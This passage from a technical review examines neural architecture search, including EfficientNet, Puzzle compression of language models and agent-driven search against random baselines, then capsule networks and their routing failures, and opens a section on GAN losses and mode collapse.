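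Lindauer and Hutter counted more than 300 papers after Zoph and Le's, with CIFAR-10 and the Penn Treebank still dominant, and compared this to testing on a training set of two examples. Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, argue that the tables reinforced this narrow focus, because they cover small convolutional cells for image classification and most later research stayed within that setting. That seems right, since a researcher who can look up a result has little reason to run experiments on a harder task. Lindauer and Hutter also warn that on many existing benchmarks random search often comes within 0.5% of the best possible result.

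### Image networks from search, and the ResNets they were meant to replace

The best-known image networks found by architecture search are Google's EfficientNets. A search program designed the smallest, B0, under a fixed limit on arithmetic operations per image, and Google then enlarged it with a rule that increases depth, width and image size together. *EfficientNet* (2019) reports 77.3% accuracy on ImageNet for B0. When enlarged to about 1.8 billion operations per image, the network reached 81.1% with the rule and about 79% when only one of the three dimensions grew. So search supplied the starting point, and a good part of the family's accuracy came from the scaling rule.

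Networks found by search were usually compared with the ResNet, a human design from 2015. The PyTorch software library's copy of the 50-layer version scores 76.1%, 4 points below EfficientNet-B2, but the two networks had different training recipes. Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, changed only how ResNet-50 was trained, using 600 epochs, heavier image augmentation and a different loss. They then trained EfficientNets with the same recipe.

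| Network | Earlier accuracy | Accuracy with the new recipe | Operations per image | Images per second on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 80.4% | 4.1 billion | 2,537 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.1% | 77.0% | 0.4 billion | 3,702 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 80.1% | 80.4% | 1.0 billion | 1,787 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 82.9% | 81.6% | 4.2 billion | 561 |

ResNet-50 caught up with EfficientNet-B2 in accuracy, and it processes 1.4 times as many images per second despite needing four times as much arithmetic. The four-point gain is too large to be chance, since accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.10 points across 100 runs of a shorter version of the training recipe.

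Giving every network the same recipe can still favour one of them, however. Wightman and colleagues tuned the new recipe for ResNet-50, and EfficientNet-B4 did 1.3 points worse with it than with its own recipe. They also compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a network of about the same size but a different type. ResNet-50 led by 79.9% to 79.6% with a recipe tuned for it, but trailed by 79.2% to 80.4% with one tuned for DeiT-S. EfficientNet-B4 with its own recipe also stayed slightly ahead of their best 152-layer ResNet, by 82.9% to 82.7%.

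In *Revisiting ResNets* (2021), Bello, Fedus and colleagues, including Zoph of the 2016 search paper, got a similar result with larger networks. New training methods alone raised a 200-layer ResNet's accuracy from 79.0% to 82.2%, and two small changes to the architecture brought it to 83.4%. With a training setup close to EfficientNet's, their rescaled ResNets trained 1.7 to 2.7 times faster than EfficientNets on TPUs at about the same accuracy.

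This is because the EfficientNet search limited arithmetic operations, which are only a proxy for speed. A chip also spends time moving data in and out of memory, and EfficientNet's layers need a lot of that for each calculation. One of the rescaled ResNets needs 1.8 times as many operations as EfficientNet-B6 to reach the same 84.0% accuracy, yet it takes 1.1 seconds per training step, compared with 3.0 for EfficientNet-B6.

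Designers of networks for phones had already begun to measure speed directly. *NetAdapt* (2018) describes a program that shrinks a trained network to fit a device, guided by measured running time or energy use. *Searching for MobileNetV3* (2019) combines NetAdapt with a search over the network's blocks that aims for a running time of about 80 milliseconds. This line of work continues in *MobileNetV4* (2024), which uses search and reports 87% accuracy on ImageNet at 3.8 milliseconds on the accelerator chip of a Pixel 8 phone. The industry benchmark MLPerf Mobile has adopted one of the MobileNetV4 networks. Search accounts for only part of the 87% result, which also depends on new building blocks and on distillation (training one network to imitate another).

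### Puzzle: search inside a finished language model

The clearest current use of architecture search is in making large language models cheaper to run. *Puzzle* (2024), from the chip maker NVIDIA, introduced a method that starts from a finished model, the parent, and swaps parts of it for cheaper ones. Such a model is a stack of layers, each with two main parts. The attention part lets the model use earlier tokens (words or pieces of words), and has to keep data about them in memory. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately. Some layers matter much more than others, so shrinking all of them equally is wasteful. Puzzle works as follows:

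1. It builds a library of alternatives for every layer. For the Llama-Nemotron models, these dropped the attention part or cut the feed-forward part to between 87% and 10% of its size. Each alternative trains separately to imitate the block it would replace.
2. It measures what each alternative costs in time and memory on the target hardware.
3. It puts one alternative at a time into the otherwise unchanged parent and scores how much the model's output suffers.
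4. It solves an integer program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns are whole numbers, to pick one alternative per layer.
5. The assembled model then trains for a while to imitate the parent, because parts chosen separately do not fit together perfectly.

The integer program in step 4 is

maximise Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

subject to Σⱼ xᵢⱼ = 1 for every layer i, and Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ C

where xᵢⱼ is 1 if layer i gets alternative j and 0 otherwise, qᵢⱼ is the quality score, cᵢⱼ the cost and C the limit. There can be several limits at once, for example on speed and on memory.

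Adding up the quality scores makes the search feasible. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B has 36 layers. With six possible sizes for each feed-forward part and two possible kinds of attention in 18 of the layers, there are about 3 × 10³³ architectures, but Puzzle has to score only about 200 single replacements.

*Llama-Nemotron* (2025) reports results on two models from Meta. Puzzle cut the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3 to 49 billion, and the smaller model produced text five times as fast when both ran on a single H100, an NVIDIA GPU. One H100 is a poor set-up for the parent, so the fairer figure is the gain of at least 2.17 times over the parent in its best configuration, spread over four GPUs. Puzzle also cut the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1 to 253 billion, which made latency, the delay in producing text, 1.71 times lower. That model scored 88.1 against the parent's 88.6 on MMLU, a broad knowledge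 test, and 80.4 against 69.6 on a set of maths problems. The improvement in maths more likely came from NVIDIA's further training on 88 billion tokens than from removing parts of the model.

*Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration* (Bercovich, Ailon and colleagues, February 2026) applied the method to gpt-oss-120B. Each of the model's feed-forward parts contains 128 small networks, called experts, of which only a few process any given token. In each layer, Puzzle could keep between 8 and 128 experts and could restrict attention to the last 8,192 tokens. The team aimed for 1.6 times the original model's speed on long texts and 1.2 times on short ones. Puzzle removed a quarter of the experts and restricted attention in 8 of the 18 layers that had used the whole text.

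On a server with eight GPUs, the resulting 88-billion-weight model ran 1.63 times as fast as its parent on long texts and 1.22 times as fast on short ones. On a single GPU, where the parent often has room for only one request at a time, it was 2.82 times as fast. These figures count tokens per second, which overstates the gain if the new model writes longer answers. Measured by completed requests, it was at most 1.29 times as fast. Its average accuracy matched or slightly exceeded the parent's, after a round of reinforcement learning that the parent did not get.

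The usual quality score can also miss the damage from restricted attention, because it compares the model's next-token predictions, which depend mostly on nearby text. Bercovich and colleagues instead scored those replacements by accuracy on a test of reasoning over long documents.

A deeper problem is that a model's quality is not really the sum of its layers' scores. Shrinking one layer changes what the later layers receive, so a layer that looked dispensable in the intact parent may turn out to matter. *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (Bercovich, Abramovich and colleagues, July 2026) describes a version of the method that works in three rounds. Each round shrinks the model moderately, retrains it briefly and recomputes the scores. This gave better accuracy than a single round with the same final target. The process cut NVIDIA's own Nemotron-3-Super from 120.7 to 75.3 billion weights. An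 eight-GPU server then produced about twice as much text at the same speed per user, and one H100 could hold eight requests of a million tokens each at once, up from one. Compression hurt software engineering performance most, and the team used further reinforcement learning to restore it.

All of these figures come from NVIDIA. They compare each new model with its parent, so they measure the whole pipeline, including retraining, and not the integer program alone. That is still the right comparison for someone who pays for the servers.

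*DASH* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also adapts DARTS for this job. It mixes several kinds of attention in each layer, as DARTS mixed operations, but freezes the model's weights and adjusts only each kind's share of the mix, with a penalty for choices that need more compute. One search takes about 20 minutes on one GPU, not counting the training before and after it. With the same two kinds of attention to choose from, DASH beat the best rival on a long-text benchmark by 2.2 points when it could keep few full-attention layers, and by 0.5 when it could keep many. The rivals' scores come from another team's paper, so the smaller lead may not mean much.

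### Why the narrower goal suited search

In 2018 the goal was the highest accuracy on CIFAR-10, where a search strategy could gain only about 0.3 points. Puzzle's goal is to keep accuracy roughly the same while reducing running time. Engineers can measure running time directly, so they don't need 16 seeds to establish a 1.6-times speed-up.

There is also more for a search to find. In the July 2026 model, the share of expert capacity that Puzzle kept ranged from 8.7% in one layer to 62.3% in another, which few engineers would have guessed. The best design also depends on the length of the text, because attention needs more memory for long texts than for short ones. Human experts had excellent networks for small photographs long before search programs existed, but they have no ready-made design for every combination of model, chip and text length.

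Some of the useful work appeared during the boom, including *NetAdapt*, which came out in the same year as DARTS. Measuring running time directly does not solve everything, because Puzzle still relies on proxy measures for quality, and its developers had to change how they computed those measures twice in 2026.

### Random search against AI agents

AI agents, language models that write and run code by themselves, have revived the broader ambition of designing a good network for any task. They have also revived the question of whether such methods do better than random search.

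Jeong and colleagues built AgentNAS, in which a language model proposes networks, trains them and picks the best. It then turns that network into a template with up to 20 slots and up to eight alternatives for each, and a conventional search method tries combinations. The system beat the published baselines on 11 of 17 tasks, ranging from images to chess positions. Inside the template, random search and an evolutionary method each did best on three of six tasks.

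The search space mattered far more than the search strategy. On a task that involves recognising tiled photographs, random search had an error of 11.3% after 160 trials in the language model's space, against 69.1% after 1,000 trials in a much more open space from earlier work. This supports the 2019 explanation that random search does well when someone has already filled the space with good candidates, which a language model trained on the research literature can now do.

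AgentNAS also shows why random seeds still matter. In the main results, the final search cut the error on one task from 45.1% to 38.7%, but over ten seeds the average error fell only from 47.4% to 45.2%. Jeong and colleagues repeated six tasks this way. The improvement was statistically significant on three, and the average got slightly worse on the other three.

Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, analysed 10,469 experiments that two agents ran over 27 days to detect collisions in dashcam videos. After 50 experiments the agents' best score was 0.985 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.965 for configurations drawn at random from the whole space. But random draws from the configurations that the agents had already proposed reached 0.988. Li notes that this does not make random search superior, because the agents had chosen those configurations. The comparison deserves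 limited weight, since the same paper gives the best score of the campaign as 0.9245, which is lower than all three scores above.

The most carefully designed study is Wijaya (2026), *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*, which covers 3,106 short training runs on English text, proteins and drug-like molecules written as strings of characters. One agent could change anything, another could change only hyperparameters, and a third condition drew architectures at random. On English, changes to the architecture accounted for 81% of the full agent's improvement over the default network. On molecules, the agent that only tuned hyperparameters did better than the one that could also change the architecture.

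The full agent searched significantly more efficiently than random architecture search on molecules, but not on proteins or English. The molecules result is doubtful evidence that the agent was good at designing networks, because the agent could tune hyperparameters while random search kept the defaults, and tuning was what helped on molecules. Separating skill at design from skill at tuning would require letting random search tune hyperparameters too. With only three to five runs per condition, the experiment could also have missed a real advantage for the agent on English.

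## Capsule networks and why they did not scale

Capsule networks were an attempt to replace the basic unit of a neural network, whereas architecture search looks for better ways to arrange existing units. An ordinary neuron outputs one number, while a capsule is a small group of neurons that outputs a vector, a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow. The arrow's length gives the probability that a particular object, or part of an object, is in the image. Its direction describes the object's pose, which includes its position, size and tilt.

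Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, proposed capsules with two colleagues in 2011. The boom began with *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017), which presented a capsule network that recognized handwritten digits about as well as the best systems of the time.

### What Hinton thought convolutional networks lacked

A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so a feature it learns in one part of an image works in every other part. This does not hold for changes in rotation, size or slant. To recognise an object in a new orientation, the network needs either extra filters or training images for that orientation. Sabour and colleagues argue that the number of filters or images needed grows exponentially with the number of ways an object can vary. With ten steps each for rotation, width, height and slant, there are 10,000 combinations.

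They also objected to max-pooling, a common step that keeps only the strongest response in each small patch of the image and discards its exact location. Hinton was still arguing against convolutional networks in a 2020 keynote at a leading AI conference, according to TechTalks' *Understanding the limits of CNNs, one of AI’s greatest achievements* (2020).

Capsules were meant to avoid both problems by keeping the pose and calculating with it. The position of a nose relative to its face stays the same from any viewpoint, so a single matrix can turn the pose of the nose into a prediction for the pose of the face. If the nose and the mouth predict a face in the same position and at the same tilt, there is probably a face, because a pose consists of several numbers, which rarely all match by chance. Repeating this over many layers would build a tree of parts and wholes for each image, which the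 researchers call a parse tree, after the diagrams of sentence grammar.

### Routing by agreement

The network has to work out which whole each part belongs to. Sabour and colleagues do this with a short procedure called routing by agreement, which runs separately for every image. Let u_i be the output of lower capsule i, and v_j the output of upper capsule j.

1. Each lower capsule makes a prediction, or vote, for each upper capsule: û_ij = W_ij u_i, where W_ij is a matrix that the network learns in training.
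2. Each lower capsule divides itself among the upper capsules in shares that add up to 1: c_ij = exp(b_ij) / Σₖ exp(b_ik). Every b starts at zero, so the shares start out equal.
3. Each upper capsule adds up its votes, weighted by the shares: s_j = Σᵢ c_ij û_ij.
4. A "squashing" function keeps the direction of s_j but brings its length below 1, so that the length can serve as a probability: v_j = (|s_j|² / (1 + |s_j|²)) · (s_j / |s_j|).
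5. Each b_ij goes up by the dot product û_ij · v_j, which is large when the vote points the same way as the combined result.

Steps 2 to 5 then repeat, usually for three passes in total. Gradient descent trains the matrices W, but the procedure recalculates the shares for every image.

Suppose one lower capsule has detected a loop and another a stroke, and the upper capsules represent the digits 6 and 9. With made-up numbers, both lower capsules predict (2, 0) for the 6. For the 9, the loop capsule predicts (0, 2) and the stroke capsule predicts (0, −1), so their predictions conflict.

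In the first pass all shares are 0.5. The 6 receives 0.5 × (2, 0) + 0.5 × (2, 0) = (2, 0), which has a squared length of 4, so its squashed length is 4/5 = 0.80. The 9 receives 0.5 × (0, 2) + 0.5 × (0, −1) = (0, 0.5), which has a squared length of 0.25, so its squashed length is 0.25/1.25 = 0.20. The loop's dot product is 2 × 0.80 = 1.6 with the 6 and 2 × 0.20 = 0.4 with the 9. The loop's new share for the 6 is exp(1.6) / (exp(1.6) + exp(0.4)) = 0.77. The stroke's dot products are 1.6 and −0.2, so its new share for the 6 is 0.86.

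| Pass | Loop's shares (6, 9) | Stroke's shares (6, 9) | Length of the 6 | Length of the 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.77, 0.23 | 0.86, 0.14 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.94, 0.06 | 0.98, 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.01 |

The network gives 6 a high score after three passes, but 6 already had the highest score after the first pass, before routing had changed any of the shares.

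### The 2017 results

Sabour and colleagues' network was small. Two convolutional layers fed 1,152 lower capsules of eight numbers each, and these fed ten upper capsules of 16 numbers, one for each digit. Routing happened only between these two layers of capsules, so the tree it built was very short. A second network learned to redraw the input image from the capsule of the correct digit, which pushed that capsule to store details of the digit's shape. When the researchers changed one of a capsule's 16 numbers, the redrawn digit became wider, thicker or more slanted.

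They tested it on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and on a harder version in which two digits overlap.

| Test error | Convolutional baseline | Capsules, one pass | Capsules, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.39% | 0.29% | 0.25% |
| Overlapping digits | 8.1% | 7.5% | 5.2% |

In a single pass the shares never change, so the middle column shows a capsule network without routing. On MNIST, routing lowered the error by 0.04 percentage points, or four of the 10,000 test images. Without the redrawing network, routing did not help (0.35% error with routing, 0.34% without). On overlapping digits it removed almost a third of the errors, which was the paper's main evidence for routing.

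A third test, affNIST, measured robustness. The networks were trained on digits that had only been shifted within the image, then tested on digits that were also rotated, slanted or resized. The capsule network scored 79% and a convolutional network 66%, although both scored about 99.2% on ordinary digits.

On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of seven capsule networks had an error rate of 10.6%, which Sabour and colleagues acknowledge was about what convolutional networks achieved when first tried on the dataset. They blamed the varied backgrounds, which a capsule network also has to account for. They compared capsules with recurrent networks for speech recognition at the start of the century, which were better in principle but needed many small insights before they could beat a mature technology. This was a reasonable position in 2017.

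### New ways to route

Most of the follow-up work kept the general design and changed the routing. The survey *Learning with Capsules* (2022) mentions many such variants. Hinton, Sabour and Frosst published the best known in 2018, under the name matrix capsules with EM routing. It stores the pose as a matrix and the probability of presence as a separate number. Each upper capsule then treats the votes it receives as a cluster with a bell-curve shape. One step computes the average and spread of each cluster, and the other reassigns every vote according to how well it fits each cluster. An upper capsule becomes active if its votes lie close together. (EM stands for expectation-maximisation, a standard clustering method.)

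Other variants removed the repeated passes. In self-attention routing, which Mazzia, Salvetti and Chiaberge introduced in 2021, the network computes the shares in one parallel step from the similarity among the votes. In self-routing, a small trained network inside each capsule predicts its shares without using agreement.

Some capsule networks did well on small tasks. *An Algorithm for Routing Capsules in All Domains* (Heinsen, 2019) reported 99.1% accuracy on smallNORB, a set of grey images of toys photographed from many angles, using about 272,000 weights. That was the best published result at the time, and it took 50 epochs of training, compared with 300 for the EM network that held the previous record. The same routing method, placed on top of a frozen language model, also set a record for classifying the sentiment of film reviews.

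### Routing against no routing

These results compare whole networks, so they don't show how much the routing itself contributes. Paik, Kwak and Kim (2019) tested this in *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm*. They put a capsule layer on top of a standard 34-layer ResNet and tried five routing methods. For each method, they also ran two otherwise identical versions with the routing switched off, one with equal strengths for all the links and one with random strengths between 0.8 and 1.2. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs.

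| Routing method | Equal links | Random links | Three passes | Ten passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2017 | 90.86% | 91.09% | 88.41% | 86.49% |
| EM routing | 93.03% | 93.17% | 92.56% | 92.35% |
| Optimisation-based | 93.39% | 93.31% | 93.16% | 92.32% |
| Group-equivariant | 91.36% | 91.27% | 91.51% | 90.29% |
| Attention-based | 93.20% | 93.08% | 70.27% | 42.57% |

Only the group-equivariant method did better with routing, and its gain of 0.15 points was smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was about 0.8. On smallNORB, which researchers chose because it tests changes of viewpoint, no routing method beat both fixed alternatives. On rotated and shifted digits, the original method scored two to three points lower with routing than without it.

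Paik and colleagues then trained networks with routing and turned the routing off only for testing. Accuracy mostly stayed the same or rose slightly. They also shuffled the neurons into arbitrary new capsules and saw no harm, though this should have ruined any capsule that represented a particular part.

They traced part of the problem to a feedback loop in step 5. A slightly stronger link pulls the upper capsule towards its own vote, which raises the dot product and strengthens the link further. Nothing in the procedure limits this. In the example of the 6 and the 9, ten rounds of updates would assign less than a millionth of either part to the 9. The network therefore gives nearly all the weight to one interpretation, whether or not the image justifies it.

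Paik and colleagues got no better results when they replaced the ResNet with a two-layer network or used stacks of two to five capsule layers. These tests address the possible objection that the ResNet had already done most of the processing before the capsules received any input. The researchers still concluded that capsules needed a better routing method, rather than that the idea had failed.

### Robustness against a better baseline

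The 13-point lead on affNIST was the most striking evidence that capsules handle new viewpoints. Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021), in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, found that the convolutional baseline was weak. It had 5×5 filters, against 9×9 in the capsule network, and lacked global average pooling, a common last step that averages each feature over the whole image. They built a plain network with 9×9 filters and global average pooling, and stopped training each network at about 99.2% on ordinary digits, as the 2017 paper had done. They averaged the scores over five runs.

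| Network | Weights | affNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional baseline of 2017 | 35.4 million | 66% |
| Capsule network of 2017 | 13.5 million | 79% |
| Capsules without routing | 13.5 million | 81.8% |
| Capsules without routing, with shared matrices | 7.5 million | 93.2% |
| Plain network with average pooling | 5.3 million | 94.1% |

The plain network beat the original capsule network by 15 points. Its lead over the simplified capsule network was small enough to be noise, and Gu and colleagues point out that this simplified version amounts to average pooling. So the most robust networks discarded the locations of features, which Hinton had criticised convolutional networks for doing.

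On overlapping digits, by contrast, average pooling hurt because it merges the two digits into one summary, while routing raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.3%. Gu and colleagues attribute this gain to extra modelling capacity rather than to grouping parts. As evidence, they took the old baseline, which has fully connected layers instead of pooling, and gave it large filters and fewer units. It scored 97.1%, against 95.2% for the capsule network. This is a fair reply, though they needed a different plain network for each task and say that no single one beat capsules on everything.

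They also found that two parts of the design had some benefit. The redrawing network and the squashing function made individual numbers correspond more closely to properties such as rotation or width, including in ordinary convolutional networks. Routing weakened this correspondence.

### Is there a parse tree?

Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, tested whether capsule networks form parse trees. They trained 121 architectures, 81 for affNIST and 40 for CIFAR-10, with one to eight routing layers. If the theory is right, the connections between capsules should change with the image, and a capsule's length should stay the same when an object only rotates or shifts.

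Neither happened. Their main example had 16 capsules in each layer except the last, and they trained it ten times. They measured how much the connections changed between images on a scale from zero, for fixed connections, to the number of available targets, for fully flexible ones. The two middle routing layers scored 1.7 out of 7 and 1.8 out of about 6, so each capsule sent its output to much the same place whatever the image showed. The capsules in the first layer were active for every image, so their activity could not indicate which parts were present. Their lengths also changed when the researchers rotated, slanted, resized or shifted the digits.

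Only six or seven targets were available because the other capsules had died, meaning their length stayed near zero for every image. In the fourth layer, 63% of the capsules were dead. In the best model with five routing layers, 29 of the 32 capsules in one layer were dead.

Capsules can die, meaning their outputs get stuck near zero, because of the first step of routing. Each vote is a matrix times a capsule's output, so the training signal that adjusts the matrix is proportional to the output, and the signal that adjusts the output is proportional to the matrix. Once both are close to zero, neither can grow back. Capsules in the last layer avoid this because the loss acts on them directly and forces each to become active when its digit appears. Added layers lack this direct signal, so their capsules are likely to die. On CIFAR-10, the best accuracy was 79% with two routing layers, 69% with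 four and 43% with six.

Mitterreiter and colleagues compared routing with equal links again, but they claimed more about this comparison than their results support. On affNIST, equal links did better in all 21 models they list, by three to eight points. On CIFAR-10, routing did better in 19 of the 21, sometimes because the version with equal links barely learned, and tied in the other two. They list the models that scored best with routing, which biases the comparison in its favour. Even so, routing seems to help some networks train, although it does not build a parse tree in them.

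The same group studied only the original routing method in detail. *Vanishing Activations* (Everett, Zhong and Leontidis, 2023) extended the work to EM routing, self-routing and a third method, testing one to ten capsule layers on five datasets. With all three methods, deeper networks had more dead capsules. In a ten-layer EM network trained on photographs of ten dog breeds, every capsule was dead after 50 epochs, and accuracy was 11.9%, compared with 10% for random guessing. Self-routing, which does not depend on agreement, was affected least, but adding layers did not improve it either.

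The best ImageNet accuracy that Mitterreiter and colleagues found for a capsule network was 60.07%, from a 2019 variant. The leading networks of 2021 and 2022 scored 90.0% and 90.9%, but they had received far more development, so the 30-point gap overstates the difference due to capsules. ResNet-50 is a more modest comparison, and it scored well above 60% even with its old training recipe. The original capsule network has no published ImageNet result.

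### Was it the hardware?

Another explanation is that capsules never got a proper trial because computers were bad at running them. Barham and Isard (2019), in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, made this argument from their own experience of capsule research. GPUs and TPUs are fast at deep learning largely because engineers have hand-tuned a small set of standard operations for them. A method that needs a different operation runs slowly, so researchers have a reason to avoid it. (The general form of this idea has since become known as the hardware lottery.)

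*Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut* (2019), a paper summary on the blog The Morning Paper, reports that convolutional capsule layers run reasonably well on CPUs but not on GPUs or TPUs. Tools that generate custom code for new operations existed, but in one test on a plain convolution, an hour's search still produced code eight times slower than it should have been. The best workaround in the two main software libraries was to build the capsule operation out of standard ones, which meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times as much data as necessary. *How to Accelerate Capsule Convolutions in Capsule Networks* (2021) confirms that the operation was usually very slow and offers two ways to speed it up.

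Slow software probably limited capsule research and helps explain why so many papers stuck to tiny images, but it does not explain the results on those images. Paik and colleagues compared routing with equal links inside the same network, and equal links did as well or better with less computation. The deep networks that Mitterreiter and colleagues trained fitted on a GPU and finished training, but they performed worse than the shallow ones, and a faster chip would not have prevented the dead capsules.

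Some of the computational burden also comes from the method itself. Every pair of lower and upper capsules has its own matrix, so the original design needs 1.5 million weights in its routing layer for MNIST and 44 billion for ImageNet photographs. Software tuning can't remove those weights, though later variants avoided most of them by using a different front end.

*FastCaps* (Rahoof, Chaturvedi and Shafique, 2025) provides a partial check using purpose-built hardware. It put a capsule network on a reprogrammable chip, removed more than 99% of the network's filter weights while losing less than one point of accuracy, and simplified the routing arithmetic. The network's speed on MNIST rose from 5 to 1,351 images per second. But the work sped up the trained network, not its training, and tested it only on MNIST and a similar set of clothing pictures.

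The hardware argument best explains what researchers did not try. If each experiment takes ten times as long, a field tests fewer ideas, and it may have missed a routing method that works. But nobody has found such a method, and there is direct evidence that the published mechanism does not do what its inventors described. Everett and colleagues note that early convolutional networks also got worse as people stacked more layers, until new techniques fixed the flow of information. Skip connections, the technique used in ResNets, reduced the accuracy that capsule networks lost with depth, but the deeper networks still did not outperform shallower ones.

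### The resemblance to attention

Capsule routing looks a lot like the attention mechanism in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Sabour and colleagues described routing as "a parallel attention mechanism". Routing and attention both compare vectors with dot products, turn the results into shares with the same exponential formula, and use the shares to mix vectors.

Mitterreiter and colleagues point out an important difference in which shares add up to 1. In routing, the shares each lower capsule sends out add up to 1, so an upper capsule can end up with almost nothing. In the second pass of the example above, the 6 receives shares totalling 1.63 and the 9 only 0.37. In attention, the shares each receiver gets add up to 1, so the 6 and the 9 would both receive exactly 1. Attention also needs much less computation because it avoids a separate matrix for every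 pair.

The transformer paper appeared in June 2017, four months before the capsule paper, and attention in neural networks is older than both, so attention should not be counted as a product of the capsule boom. The documented influence runs the other way, since later capsule networks borrowed attention to replace their original routing.

### GLOM and the papers still appearing

Hinton later proposed a different design, GLOM, in *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network* (2021). The paper starts from the problem that a network cannot set aside a new group of neurons for each node of a tree when every image has a different tree. GLOM instead gives every location in the image its own set of vectors, one for each level, such as part, object and scene. Locations that belong to the same object should settle on the same vector at the object level. An object is then an "island"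 of identical vectors, and the tree consists of smaller islands inside larger ones.

Hinton presented GLOM as an idea and did not build it. *Testing GLOM's ability to infer wholes from ambiguous parts* (2022) tried a small version in which the parts were ellipses. *Modern GLOM* (September 2026) still describes a full implementation as elusive. It cites a study that found islands of this kind inside a video transformer trained only for recognition, which would mean the structure can arise without anyone designing for it. It also cites a suggestion that the transformer's form of attention turns the hierarchy upside down, so the matter is open.

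Researchers still publish papers on capsule networks. In *MSPCaps*, Hu, Han and colleagues (2025) combine features at several image scales with a routing method that needs no repeated passes. They report better accuracy than earlier capsule networks on MNIST, clothing pictures, house numbers and CIFAR-10. The 2017 paper already used all of these except the clothing pictures, so the tests have barely grown in eight years.

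Others use capsules as one component in an applied system. Tavakoli, Chandra and Bravo (2025), in *Capsule Network–Based Multimodal Fusion for Mortgage Risk Assessment from Unstructured Data Sources*, predict mortgage defaults from financial news and elevation maps, applying routing to each kind of data separately. They report a score about 3 points above the best rival on a 100-point scale. The gain comes from the whole system, which also learns how much weight to give each kind of data, so it is weak evidence that routing helps. A comparison with equal links, like the one Paik and colleagues ran in 2019, would show whether the capsules contribute.

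## Generative adversarial networks and their many variants

For several years, until 2021, generative adversarial networks (GANs) produced the most realistic artificial images. A GAN is a pair of neural networks that train against each other, one making fake data and the other trying to detect it. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the idea. Over the next few years researchers published hundreds of named variants, and large studies later tested whether these beat the original.

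### The two-player game

The generator, G, turns a list of random numbers, z, into an image, G(z). The discriminator, D, takes an image and outputs the probability that it is real. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Training alternates between two steps. The first makes the discriminator better at separating a batch of real images from a batch of fakes, and the second changes the generator so that the discriminator gives its fakes a higher probability of being real. The generator never processes a real image and learns only from the discriminator's gradient.

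In symbols, the game is

min_G max_D E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where x is a real image and E means the average. Discriminator steps raise this value and generator steps lower it.

For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

D\*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

where p_data and p_g are the probabilities of image x among the real and the generated images. If some image is three times as likely among the real ones, D\* is 0.75. Putting D\* back into the game gives −log 4 + 2·JS, where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions are and is zero only if they are identical. The generator therefore does best by reproducing the real distribution exactly, which leaves the discriminator at 0.5 for every image.

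The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum before every generator step. Reaching that optimum each time takes too much compute in practice, so Goodfellow and colleagues alternated single training steps for the two networks.

### Why the non-saturating loss trains better

In the game above, the generator minimises the minimax loss, log(1 − D(G(z))). Early in training the fakes are poor, so the discriminator rejects them with confidence and the loss becomes almost flat. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested that the generator minimise the non-saturating loss, −log D(G(z)), instead.

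The difference is easy to calculate. The discriminator's last layer produces a number a, the logit, and turns it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−a)). The gradient of the minimax loss with respect to a is −p, and that of the non-saturating loss is −(1 − p). Both losses push the logit up, but by very different amounts:

| Probability of being real that D gives a fake | Gradient size, minimax loss | Gradient size, non-saturating loss |
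|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

For an obvious fake, which the discriminator scores at 0.01, the non-saturating gradient is 99 times as large as the minimax gradient. A higher learning rate would not fix the minimax loss, because that loss also gives more weight to better fakes. If a batch contains one fake scored at 0.01 and another at 0.50, the minimax loss gives the better fake 50 times as much weight, while the non-saturating loss gives the worse one about twice as much.

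*NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) says that the non-saturating loss has no theoretical basis and serves only to give each network a strong gradient when it is losing. According to *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017), the experiments published in 2014 already used this loss. Most GANs were therefore not trained on the game that the proof describes.

### Mode collapse and instability

The best-known failure of GANs is mode collapse, in which the generator maps many different inputs to nearly the same image. A GAN trained on handwritten digits might produce only convincing 1s. The discriminator then learns to classify 1s as fake, the generator switches to 7s, and this cycle can continue without the generator ever covering all ten digits. Goodfellow and colleagues called mode collapse "the Helvetica scenario" and warned that it happens when the generator trains too much between discriminator updates.

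The non-saturating loss may make mode collapse worse. *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) shows that, with an ideal discriminator, minimising this loss amounts to minimising one measure of the distance between the real and generated distributions while increasing another. The distance it minimises is an average over generated images, so an unrealistic image adds a large penalty, but a kind of real image that the generator never produces adds none.

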